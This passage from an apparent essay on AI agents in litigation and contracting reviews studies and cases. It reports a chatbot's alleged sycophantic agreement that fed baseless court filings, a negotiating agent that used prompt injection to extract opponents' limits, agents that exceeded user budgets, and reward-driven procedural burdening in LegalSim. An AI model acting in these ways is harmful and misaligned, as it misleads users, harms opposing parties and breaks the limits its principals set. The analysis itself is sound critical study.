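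Errors can enter at later steps too. Qi and colleagues also collected 486 failed runs from customer service and programming tasks, and found that the critical error often came in the middle or later, because those agents spent the first part gathering information. Legal work also starts with gathering information, so an agent may read the papers correctly and go wrong only when it chooses the claim. A late error affects fewer of the remaining steps, but it also leaves less time for anyone to notice it.

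Early errors are the hardest to trace. *TrajAudit* (2026) tested software that diagnoses failed programming agents. The software found the faulty step 19 to 26% of the time when the error was in the first fifth of the run, and 54 to 57% of the time when it was around the middle. When the software was wrong, it usually picked a step that came too late, by 14.5 steps on average. A lawyer reviewing the plumber's case could easily make the same mistake. The lawyer might think the £350 settlement looks low, raise it to £400 and leave the date unchanged.

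### Steps that cannot be undone

An agent may find its mistake too late to fix it. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account name back. Such a restoration would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

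Many steps in a legal case are hard or impossible to undo. If the agent hasn't started the boiler claim by the March 2027 deadline, the customer has a complete defence, however clear the debt is, and an English court can't normally extend the time for an ordinary contract claim. If the agent admits in its answer to a counterclaim that the boiler leaked, the plumber will generally need the court's permission to withdraw the admission, and by then the customer may have built a case on it. If the agent turns down an offer of £1,400 because it has overvalued the claim, the customer doesn't have to offer that sum again.

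Disclosure of a privileged document is even harder to undo. A court can order the other side to return the document or bar them from using it, but it can't make their lawyers forget what they read.

Using a public AI tool had a similar result for Bradley Heppner, a company executive whom American prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after learning he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they arrested him, and his lawyers claimed privilege. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim in *United States v. Heppner*, in what he believed was the first American ruling on the question.

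Claude is not a lawyer, which Rakoff considered enough to defeat the claim to attorney-client privilege. The exchanges were not confidential either, because the privacy policy allowed Anthropic, which runs Claude, to collect what users typed, train on it and disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. Privilege also requires that the client was seeking legal advice. Rakoff thought this a closer question, but held that Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving it. He also refused to protect the reports under the work product rule, which separately shields material prepared for litigation, because they were not made by or for the lawyers and did not reflect the lawyers' strategy.

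The court also held that the reports did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. It held that even if some of what he typed was privileged information from his lawyers, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude.

Some uses of AI may still be privileged after the ruling. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) stresses that Rakoff applied the ordinary rules. Rakoff suggested that the answer might be different if a lawyer had directed the use, but that exception would not help people without a lawyer. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected AI-assisted work product, and notes that business versions of AI tools that promise confidentiality may be treated differently.

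Trade secrets are exposed in a similar way. Mondaq's *Court dismisses trade secret claim* reports that in *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, decided in January 2026, a self-represented litigant claimed that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in its public AI tool. The California judge held that she had not taken reasonable measures to keep them secret, because she had shared them with a company that owed her no duty of confidence. Her challenge to OpenAI's terms of use couldn't undo the disclosure.

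### Trajectory collapse in e-discovery

Electronic discovery, or e-discovery, is the search of a party's electronic files for documents it must give to the other side. Reviewers withhold the privileged ones and list them in a privilege log. E-discovery is a natural place to study how errors spread because it involves many similar decisions and a mistake can be permanent.

Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, use the term trajectory collapse for an early misclassification that spreads unnoticed until the whole privilege review is invalid. They sort failures by the stage at which they begin, and propose four layers of checks. Three of the layers belong to particular stages:

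| Stage | Examples of failure | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An invented precedent enters the plan, or a sub-task breaks the procedural rules | A classifier estimates whether the agent's tools can do the task, and passes it to an attorney if the estimate is below 0.70 |
| Retrieval | A search misses privileged documents, or a summary contradicts its source | None specific to this stage |
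| Reasoning | The agent invents a way to reach sealed records, or argues its way past the facts | The system discards a step that promises too little progress, and the agent tries again |
| Execution | The agent skips a tool it needs, or gives a fluent reason for a command that can't work | A trial run compares the action with a list of prohibited ones |

The fourth layer measures uncertainty by having the agent classify each document ten times. If the answers disagree by more than a set threshold, an attorney decides.

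Retrieval is the weak point of this design. The paper describes a summary that contradicts its source as particularly insidious, because it corrupts all later reasoning and leaves no obvious sign of the error. Yet no layer compares summaries with their sources. For actions outside the system, such as uploading a file, a check can also fail after the action has happened, and the system then sends a command to reverse it. Deleting an uploaded file doesn't help if somebody has already read it.

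The researchers tested the system on 5,000 synthetic documents that two attorneys had labelled, with an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Arrangement | Privileged documents wrongly cleared for handover | Documents sent to an attorney |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 8.3% | 0% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 5.1% | 12.4% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 3.2% | 23.7% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 1.7% | 47.9% |
| Attorneys review everything | 0.4% | 100% |

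At the middle threshold, the system cut the share of wrongly cleared documents by 61%, and attorneys read fewer than a quarter of the files. Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues estimate that this saves 76% of attorney hours at a comparable risk. "Comparable" understates the difference, because the system wrongly clears 3.2% of privileged documents, eight times the rate under full attorney review. Out of 1,000 privileged documents, the other side would receive 32 instead of four.

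On average, the agent working alone made its first error at step 3.2 in runs of 7.8 steps. The simulation measured how often the agent was wrong, but not how many wrong classifications came from a single early error. It is therefore plausible that one early error could make a whole review collapse, but the simulation didn't show this. The researchers also didn't test the layers separately, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

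Real files would probably be harder because, as the paper acknowledges, they contain jargon, encoded attachments and email chains with several parties, which the synthetic files may lack. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile, since the agent alone had a recall of 74%, which would normally mean that it missed 26% of the privileged documents, not 8.3%. The paper doesn't explain what its recall figure covers. For these reasons, the direction of the results is more credible than their size.

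Escalation based on uncertainty also catches only errors the agent is unsure about, and better data wouldn't remove this limit. If an agent reads the plumber's papers ten times and picks October 2020 each time, its answers show no disagreement, so the wrong date passes at any threshold.

### Text that the opponent wrote

A litigation agent is especially likely to be consistently wrong when it reads the same misleading text each time. Some of that text comes from the opponent, because the agent reads the other side's letters, defence, disclosed documents and changes to drafts. For example, the customer's defence might state that the plumber fitted the boiler in October 2020, more than six years ago. That statement is true but points to the wrong conclusion about the deadline.

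Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined the same weakness in share-trading agents. They reviewed 15 published designs, and none described both tracking where information came from and confirming it with a second source before acting. All three models they tested sold an entire holding after a single fake headline. They extend the concern to legal agents by analogy, but their experiments cover only trading.

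When lawyers read an opponent's account, they keep in mind who wrote it and check it against their own client's papers. An agent can do this at the first step if its instructions require it. But by the time it values the settlement, it may be working from a list of dates that no longer records who supplied them.

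## Strategies that follow the rules or the client's wishes and still do harm

An agent can get every date, fact and rule right and still recommend the wrong step because it is working towards the wrong goal. Suppose the plumber's customer offers £1,400 to settle the £2,000 debt. The agent correctly puts the chance of winning the full sum at 80%, which makes the claim worth £1,600, and advises the plumber to refuse. But preparing for and attending the hearing would cost him about £500 in lost earnings, which he couldn't recover from the customer. That leaves £1,100, so he should take the offer. A reviewer who checked only the law would miss this mistake.

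The agent in this example maximised the expected judgment, which is a stand-in for what the plumber wants. Developers need a stand-in because a client's real interest is hard to express as a number, while they can easily count wins, the costs an agent imposes on the opponent, or the users who approve of its answers. An agent built to win may ignore what winning costs. An agent built to put pressure on the opponent may recommend steps that hurt the customer without helping the plumber get paid. If it is built to gain the plumber's approval, it may tell him that his case is strong because he would like to hear that.

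These stand-ins also leave out duties to the court. In England and the United States, a lawyer generally has to tell the judge about a binding decision that goes against the client, even if the other side has missed it. An agent that aims only to win does better by omitting such a decision. Courts also expect the parties to keep their demands in proportion to the dispute. If the plumber asked for five years of the customer's bank records to recover £2,000, the request would be excessive even if the rules allowed him to make it.

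### LegalSim

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) studied agents that put pressure on an opponent without breaking the rules. In its simulated lawsuit, a plaintiff and a defendant take turns choosing from 13 actions, such as requesting documents, filing a motion, asking for sanctions, offering to settle or doing nothing. A rules engine, a program that applies procedural rules written as code, checks whether each action is allowed and calculates what it costs each side. Some actions block others for several turns, much as a bankruptcy filing pauses lawsuits against the debtor.

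A simulated judge then rules, partly by chance. Badhe used a permissive judge, with a 65% grant rate and few sanctions, and a strict judge, with a 35% grant rate and a much greater readiness to impose sanctions.

Four policies, or methods of choosing the next action, played against one another:

- The heuristic followed simple rules that Badhe had written by hand.
- The language model policy asked the 2024 model GPT-4o to pick each action.
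- The contextual bandit, a simple learning method, picked a broad tactic such as delay, and GPT-4o then picked an action to match.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning, learned by trial and error in 300 simulated cases against the heuristic.

Badhe measured how hard each side pressed the other with a composite exploit score:

C = 0.35 × (opponent's fees ÷ own fees) + 0.25 × (opponent's burden ÷ (1 + own burden)) + 0.25 × settlement pressure + 0.15 × compliance

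Burden is a running total of the work and trouble a party has borne. Settlement pressure rises with the number of settlement offers a party makes, and counts for more when that party's case is weak. The compliance term lowers the score of a party that incurs sanctions.

The score has no upper limit. An opponent who spends ten times as much adds 3.5 through the first term alone. Badhe flagged any case with a score of 0.6 or more, which is a low threshold. If two sides spent equally and burdened each other heavily and equally, the first two terms would bring both scores close to it. The size of the scores is therefore more informative than the share of flagged cases.

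| Policy | Win rate (a settlement counts as half) | Exploit score, permissive judge | Exploit score, strict judge | League rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.2% | 1.01 | 1.12 | −97.6 |
| Contextual bandit | 57.1% | 1.18 | 0.90 | 99.6 |
| Language model | 43.3% | 10.92 | 10.38 | 95.9 |
| Heuristic | 25.4% | 23.24 | 25.09 | −97.9 |

PPO won most often but probably wasn't the best policy. In the league, every policy played every other, and the results were used to estimate each policy's strength, as in chess ratings. PPO was level with the heuristic at the bottom. It had an advantage only over the heuristic, which it had trained against, so it may have learned little beyond how to beat that opponent. The contextual bandit won at least 56% of its games against each of the other policies, so it is a stronger candidate for the best policy.

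Although it used no AI, the heuristic policy pressed opponents hardest, with by far the highest exploit scores, and had the lowest win rate. A client whose agent behaved like this would spend money making the opponent miserable and would usually lose anyway.

Badhe reports that the agents discovered "exploit chains", sequences of permitted steps that raised the other side's costs or used up time without provoking sanctions. But the agents' rewards and instructions strongly encouraged this. The PPO agent earned 0.20 points for each unit of burden it added to the opponent and lost only 0.01 for each unit of its own costs, so adding 25 units of burden earned it as many points as the five-point bonus for winning as plaintiff. The language model's instructions described it as an adversarial litigation strategist and included delaying tactics among the examples of good moves. The simulation shows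 that agents will use procedure to burden an opponent when their objective rewards it, but not that an agent instructed to serve its client would drift into doing so.

It is also unclear whether sanctions would restrain such agents. Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably lower the exploit scores, but the published mean was 24.6 when the judge was least inclined to impose sanctions and 25.7 when the judge was most inclined, and the margins of error overlap almost completely.

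Badhe acknowledges that the simulation's findings aren't based on court data and that the simulated judge's habits never change. A human judge who has seen the same party file ten similar motions can lose patience, order that party to pay the costs, or forbid further filings without permission. The simulated cases also contain no facts or legal arguments, only a number for how strong each side's case is. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often such tactics occur or how well they work in real cases.

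### The Dela Torre filings

An agent can also do harm by adopting the client's goal without questioning it. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) describes such a case in its complaint against OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT. The complaint is one side's account, and Graciela Dela Torre, whose filings it concerns, is not a party to the suit. Nippon Life pleads everything except its own actions "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes the allegations to be true but does not claim first-hand knowledge of them.

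According to Nippon Life, Dela Torre sued it in December 2022 after it stopped paying her disability benefits. They settled in January 2024. She received a payment and gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, meaning for good. A year later she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement might have resulted from errors and missing documents. He replied on 7 January 2025 that there had been no such errors, that she had signed a release, and that the case couldn't be reopened.

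Nippon Life alleges that she uploaded this reply to ChatGPT and asked whether her lawyer was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, and that his letter invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and was an attempt to manipulate her emotionally. She then fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

The chatbot allegedly drafted a motion under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which allows a court to reopen a finished case on a few narrow grounds. If the lawyer told her that reopening was impossible, he was overstating slightly, and a chatbot that mentioned the rule would have been correct. But the grounds it chose were weak. One was that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, but the part of the rule that the motion cited covers misconduct by an opposing party. The other was that the agreement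 reached her late and contained terms she hadn't known about. Both grounds must be raised within a year of the judgment, and she entered her appearance two days before that deadline.

The court denied the motion on 13 February 2025. In the passage Nippon Life quotes, the judge found that Dela Torre had filed it because she had second thoughts about the settlement, and held that these were "not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Nippon Life adds that the court found the settlement valid and enforceable. These findings don't establish what ChatGPT told her or how much it wrote.

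The account of her other filings is mostly allegation. In March 2025 Dela Torre added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit, which she had filed against two other companies the day before the court's ruling. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all her filings in both cases, and that many of them served no legitimate purpose. In the first case, which the court had dismissed a year earlier, she subpoenaed surveillance records from the insurer and gave it five days to hand them over. In the second, she demanded medical proof from the insurer's injured lawyer after the judge had granted him more time. The complaint against OpenAI lists that lawyer among Nippon Life's attorneys, so its account of her motives may come partly from a target of her filings.

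The evidence of ChatGPT's involvement is mostly circumstantial. Nippon Life points to the style of the filings, icons in their headings that match those in ChatGPT's answers, and a citation to a case it says was invented. Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* describes the citation as garbled. Dela Torre did write in one filing that ChatGPT was a tool designed to help people like her who have no lawyer. This suggests that she used it, but doesn't show which documents she used it for.

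Reports differ on how many documents she filed. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* lists 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, 30 in all. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) gives at least 44. Product Law Perspective's *AI Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (2026) gives at least 58 to 66, and Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026) gives more than 60 and a subpoena.

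The complaint supports a higher figure. The 30 documents are those she filed in the first case after the motion to reopen it. The 44 are motions and similar papers in the second case alone, so National Law Review's total leaves out the first case. Nippon Life also lists 14 requests for judicial notice, in which a party asks the court to accept a fact without proof, and one of these is already among the 44. Counting that one only once, the total is 87, excluding the motion to reopen and her complaints in the second case.

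Nippon Life puts its legal costs and other expenses at about $300,000, or $3,400 for each of the 87 documents. Dela Torre presumably spent very little on each. Badhe's exploit score would be very high for a case like this, because its largest component is the opponent's fees divided by one's own. But Dela Torre may not have planned to run up the insurer's costs. Anyone who believes they have been cheated, and who can produce a motion in minutes, may keep trying.

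### Agreement as bad advice

ChatGPT's alleged answer about the lawyer's letter is an example of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. One likely cause is training, because companies adjust chatbots partly based on how people rate their answers, and people often prefer answers that take their side. Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI had a commercial reason and designed ChatGPT to keep users talking so that it could collect their data for training. Either cause would produce much the same answers, so a single conversation can't show which is responsible.

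Sycophancy is hard to spot in legal advice because a sycophantic answer need not misstate the law. Dela Torre asked about her lawyer's manner, and a chatbot could fairly call a letter dismissive even if the letter was correct. But she needed to know whether the release prevented her from suing again, and the answer Nippon Life describes didn't address this.

The model already had the correct advice in the letter she had uploaded, so better search tools wouldn't have helped, although they greatly improved the research scores in Drozdov and colleagues' tests.

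A chatbot's early agreement with a user can also affect its later answers. ChatGPT takes earlier messages in the same chat into account, so once it had told Dela Torre that her lawyer was manipulating her, its later answers could draw on that judgment. The motion it allegedly drafted accused the same lawyer of coercion. She may have made that accusation herself, and the complaint doesn't include enough of the conversation to tell. If the chatbot's first answer did influence the motion, an early error spread, much as the wrong date did in the boiler example.

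A tester can check a model for sycophancy by showing it the same dispute from both sides. The tester could describe the plumber's claim twice with identical facts, once as the plumber and once as the customer, and ask each time for that side's chance of winning. The two answers should add up to about 100%. If the model gives the plumber 80% and the customer 60%, at least one estimate is too high. The tester could also show the model the letter to Dela Torre and ask, as the lawyer, whether the client was being unreasonable. If the model agreed with the lawyer as readily as it had allegedly agreed with Dela Torre, its answer would depend on who was asking.

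Nippon Life's complaint contains no such comparison, and a single alleged conversation can't show how often chatbots flatter people who ask about a legal dispute. LegalSim can't show it either, because its simulation had no clients.

### Lawyers as a filter

Lawyers often tell clients to drop weak claims, as Dela Torre's lawyer did, and they have their own reasons to do so. Courts can sanction them for filing a claim with no legal basis, and a lawyer who is paid only for a win loses money on a hopeless case. Judges also remember lawyers who waste their time. Chatbot providers have had much less to lose, although that could change if Nippon Life wins its suit, which Kalish described as still pending in October 2026.

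Kalish also cites two studies in which more than 18% of filings by self-represented litigants contained writing flagged as AI-generated. Such flags can be wrong, and some of the litigants may have taken legal advice first. But no lawyer had to agree to these filings before they reached the court.

Clients could ignore a lawyer's advice before chatbots, but somebody in Dela Torre's position would have had to write the motion alone or find another lawyer, who would probably have given the same answer. Nippon Life argues that she couldn't have filed so much so often without ChatGPT. This is plausible, since writing 87 legal documents without a chatbot would exhaust most people. But some litigants managed it, and courts were restricting filings by people who repeatedly brought hopeless claims long before chatbots existed.

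Lawyers don't always prevent harmful strategies either. Judges have had to hold lawyers to the federal rule against baseless filings for decades. Lawyers who charge by the hour also earn more from longer cases, so their interests can conflict with their clients'. Badhe notes that some of the tactics that emerged in LegalSim are already familiar from legal practice. If so, an agent could learn them from lawyers' past work.

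The filter also stops good claims, because a lawyer has to ask whether a case will pay as well as whether it will succeed. A lawyer could turn down the plumber's claim as unprofitable however strong it is, and might have done the same with the £7,000 claim that Tamires Camal Taquidir won with Garfield's help.

Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, reports that people without lawyers brought half of all new cases in the American federal appeal courts in 2025. Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown, told her that such litigants often can't put an argument in the form a court requires. AI can help with that, he said, but it can also make a mistaken argument look convincing. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a research aid that "advances access to justice in courts", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

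Judging which filter does less harm would require knowing how often lawyers turn away claims that would have succeeded and how often chatbots encourage claims that fail. The first is especially hard to measure because claims that lawyers decline often never reach a court. Dela Torre's case is at most one example of a chatbot encouraging a claim that fails.

A chatbot also has options between agreeing and refusing to help. It could have told Dela Torre that Rule 60(b) existed, that courts grant such motions sparingly, and that she had until 24 January to file one. It could have explained that the ground she wanted to use covers misconduct by the other side. If her own lawyer had made her sign a blank page, her complaint was mainly against him, and she might have had a claim for negligence or a reason to report him to his regulator. It could also have warned her that the motion might breach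 the settlement. She might still have filed it, but she would have known the risks and that she might have a complaint against her own lawyer.

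## Errors in contracts and negotiations

A contract usually goes only to the other party, who may gain more by leaving a mistake alone, whereas a court filing goes to a judge and to an opponent who gains by finding mistakes. After signing a contract, both sides read it again only if something goes wrong, which may be years later or never. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) describes hidden defects of this kind, which a party later uses as leverage in a dispute. In theory either party can benefit, so a defect can hurt the side that drafted the contract.

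Most of the evidence about AI systems in deals comes from simulations.

### From the first document to the signature

Suppose the plumber's business has grown and he wants to buy a smaller firm for £150,000. His agent starts by reading the firm's contracts, leases and loans. A typical failure is to miss a change-of-control clause, which lets the other party end a contract if the business gets a new owner. The firm's contract with its biggest customer, a housing association that provides 40% of its income, has such a clause, but it was added later in a two-page letter. An agent that reads only the original contract won't find it. An agent that opens the letter may still leave the clause out of its report, as agents often did with facts in Harvey's benchmark.

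The agent then lists the risks. Even if it finds the clause, it could still fail by listing it as a routine consent among thirty other points. The plumber needs someone to connect the clause with the customer's share of income, which is in a different document.

Next, the agent chooses the terms to ask for. A standard form would probably give the plumber warranties, which are the seller's promises that certain facts about the business are true. But the housing association could still leave even if every warranty were true. The plumber needs a different term, under which he doesn't have to complete the purchase until the housing association has agreed to stay.

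The two sides then exchange drafts, usually with a redline, a version that marks what has changed. Geng and Liu found agents dropping required sections while they edited. If the redline doesn't show such a cut, a reviewer who reads only the marked changes will miss it. Agents can also give up too much at this stage to close the deal. At signature, an agent might send out the second-to-last draft instead of the final one, or name the wrong company as the seller.

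Software can catch some of these errors. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a check that compares each clause with the client's template, first for anything missing and then for anything added. The check works well for errors in the clause itself but badly for errors in a definition ten pages earlier.

### A liability cap tied to the wrong fees

A sensible edit could cause this kind of error in the plumber's maintenance contract with the landlord. The landlord pays a retainer of £500 a month, or £6,000 a year, plus about £24,000 a year for repairs, which the plumber invoices separately. The first draft defines "Fees" as the retainer alone, gives the landlord fourteen days to pay the Fees, and caps the plumber's liability for damage to the building at one year's Fees.

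The plumber's agent notices that the fourteen-day payment rule doesn't cover repairs, which make up most of the money owed under the contract. It adds repair invoices to the definition of "Fees". The landlord agrees, and the plumber will now get paid sooner. But the cap uses the same definition, so the change also raises the cap from £6,000 to £30,000.

Two years later, a joint he fitted fails and the water causes £28,000 of damage. He owes the full amount under the contract he signed, but would have owed only £6,000 under the first draft.

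A comparison with the template would not reveal the problem with the liability clause, because its wording never changed. The landlord's agent may have noticed the effect but had no reason to object. The plumber would probably never find out. If the chance of such a leak is 2% a year, there is about a 90% chance that five years will pass without one. Years without complaints are therefore weak evidence that an agent drafts well.

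A reviewer could have caught this error by searching the text for every clause that uses the changed definition and working out the result in pounds. The search is simple, but somebody has to think of it.

### Agents that negotiate with each other

Concessions are harder to judge than definitions, because giving something up is often the right way to reach a deal. Some companies already leave such decisions to software. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart has used a system from Pactum since 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff couldn't handle one by one.

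Vaccaro and her co-authors ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from the instructions.

A language model scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often than colder agents but got less from the deals they reached, while dominant agents got more. In the lease and job negotiations, warm agents still earned more overall because fewer of their talks failed. People chose what instructions to write, so these results are only correlations, but they suggest that a developer who judges an agent by how many deals it closes may end up with one that concedes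 too much. Whether that hurts the client depends on the alternative to the deal; a plumber, for example, is better off with no maintenance contract than with one that pays less than his costs.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself did so partly through prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made the other agents reveal what they would accept. A draft contract could contain the same kind of command. Other agents' ratings of it were in the bottom 4%. The agent with the best combined results didn't attack anyone. Its instructions made it prepare at length and hide its notes from the opponent. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

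A high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the contracts are good. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over supply contracts while each side held private information. They agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint value, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal rational negotiators. After a deduction for delay, the agents kept 66.2% of the value, while the ideal negotiators kept 96.4%. These averages imply that each extra round reduced the value by roughly 15%. That is a steep deduction for software that can answer in seconds, so the loss would be much smaller in many real negotiations. More capable models created more value and were less likely to accept a contract that left their own side worse off.

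The results are worse when agents have to write a contract in ordinary language and then perform it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested this with tasks such as a catering contract. In one setting, only three of nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better than the models. The agents didn't add contingency clauses unless instructed to. These clauses set out what happens if circumstances change, for example if half the guests cancel. A human reader could easily miss the omission, since a contract without such a clause looks complete. The agents also broke agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90% of runs.

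### When one side has the stronger model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automated but Risky Game* that better models usually negotiated better prices. They had nine models bargain over 50 products, drawn from a set of electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five different budgets. Both sides knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

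Zhu and colleagues measured how much money a weak agent loses for its user by having three weaker models negotiate with a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. Compared with deals DeepSeek-R1 made with itself, prices were 7 to 14% lower when a weaker model was the seller, but only 1 to 2% higher when a weaker model was the buyer. Zhu and colleagues treat the lower prices as the seller's lost earnings, but the loss of profit would be larger in percentage terms. If an item cost the seller $80 and would normally sell for $100, a 14% lower price would cut the profit from $20 to $6, a 70% loss.

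The comparison uses 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average price in the baseline was about $1.4 million, so expensive property probably dominates the result. The list price may also have protected weak buyers by showing them what the product normally cost. A custom contract has no list price, so a weak agent could do worse when negotiating one.

Anthropic ran a similar comparison with real goods in *Project Deal*, a one-week market in which its Claude models bought and sold things for employees. It announced the results in April 2026. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, each of the 69 participants had $100, and Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agent should negotiate. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the deals were worth just over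 $4,000 in total. Sellers represented by Opus, the stronger model, got $2.68 more per item, and buyers represented by it paid $2.45 less. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $22.

The participants with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't clearly notice their disadvantage. They were a self-selected group of colleagues trading cheap items, as 4o4 AI's *Anthropic created a test marketplace for agent-on-agent commerce* notes, so the exact sums are a poor guide to commercial contracts. The disadvantage would probably be harder to notice in those contracts, because a plumber can't see the contract a better agent would have got him, whereas someone selling a used bicycle can look up the prices of others.

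A model that bargains well doesn't always follow its user's instructions. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, o3 had the strongest results on price but exceeded the buyer's budget at a rate of 2.7%, compared with 0.4% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate, at 11.8%. These figures include cases where the budget was below the seller's cost and the agent should have walked away.

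Some agents with a budget 20% above the list price paid more than the list price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of almost nine percentage points between the extremes. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a buyer who can't afford the list price can only buy at a discount. Still, the results suggest a risk for anyone who tells an agent the lowest settlement they would take. If the plumber says he would accept £1,400 of the £2,000 he is owed, the agent may stop bargaining at £1,400. Yet the agent needs that number to decide when to refuse an offer.

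### The pari passu clause

Lawyers also put terms they don't understand into contracts, and did so long before they had AI agents. The best documented example is the pari passu clause in government bonds, which Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott studied in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2012). The first chapter opens by describing a law firm's computer program that produced a contract three and a half minutes after a junior associate entered the type of bond and issuer.

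Pari passu means "in equal step". When a company goes bankrupt, creditors who rank pari passu share what is left in proportion to what they are owed. If the company owes them $50,000 and has $30,000, each gets 60% of what it is owed. Government bonds had contained pari passu clauses since at least the late nineteenth century, but it was unclear what the clause meant in them, because nobody can liquidate a country.

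Peru had renegotiated its debts, but the hedge fund Elliott Associates refused the new terms. In 2000 Elliott argued that the pari passu (equal ranking) clause barred Peru from paying the creditors who had accepted unless it also paid Elliott in proportion. A court in Brussels heard only Elliott's side and ordered the clearing house Euroclear not to pass on Peru's payments.

Most of the lawyers whom Gulati and Scott interviewed thought the clause made little or no sense in a government bond, but they were unwilling to change it. Some feared that courts would then adopt Elliott's reading of all the older contracts. Others expected investors to pay less for a bond with unusual wording. Few could explain the clause. Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati report in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu* that lawyers often account for such terms with origin myths.

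The risky wording even became more common. Credit Slips' *Argentina’s (not so) unusual pari passu clause* (2012) found that nearly half of the bonds issued in the 2000s used language that worked the same way as Argentina's. Allegra Laboratory's *Boilerplate Clauses as Pragmatic Knowledge Practices* recounts that in 2012 an American court held that Argentina had breached its clause by paying the creditors who had accepted new bonds but not those who had refused.

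Better research tools wouldn't have solved this problem, because the lawyers already knew about the Brussels ruling. An agent could find every contract that contains the clause and draft a replacement in an afternoon. That would save labor, but lawyers would still fear what courts and investors would do. An agent that draws on past contracts will also tend to choose the most common wording, even if no one remembers its purpose. If a lawyer asks why a clause is there, a language model will probably produce a fluent explanation, much like the origin myths, even if no good reason exists.

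When an agent freely rewrites standard clauses, the parties lose the benefit of earlier court rulings on the standard wording. Those rulings give everyone who uses the same words some idea of their rights and obligations.

### Correcting the contract after signature

The easiest way to correct the plumber's liability cap would be for both parties to sign an amendment. But after the leak, the landlord would give up £22,000 by signing, so the plumber would probably have to go to court.

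He could ask a court for rectification, which corrects the written contract to match what the parties had agreed. Under English law he would generally need convincing evidence that both sides had meant the cap to stay at £6,000, or that the landlord knew of his mistake and kept quiet. An email agreeing to a cap of "one year's retainer" would help him a great deal. But if two agents exchanged the drafts and neither client thought about the cap, the clients may have had no shared intention for the court to give effect to.

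The doctrine of mistake can undo a contract, but it is narrow. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal explained that the mistake generally has to concern a term of the contract, not the reasons for making it. They gave the example of the English case *Statoil*, in which a company settled a claim over a ship's late unloading for too little because its employee thought the unloading had finished on 13 October instead of 24 October. The other side noticed and said nothing, but the settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms. The plumber who accepted £350 because his agent had the wrong deadline would face the same difficulty, even if the customer had spotted the error.

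*Quoine* concerned contracts made by two computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it automatically. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's offers. Six days later hardly any offers were left. The exchange's software then calculated that two other traders could no longer cover their loans, and bought the currency ether for them at the best price available.

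B2C2's program had too few market prices to work with, so it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, although the ether was worth only about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. In their view, the two traders had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, because both programs had worked as designed. Because B2C2's program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the majority looked at what its programmer knew from when he wrote it until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. He had set the price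 mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.
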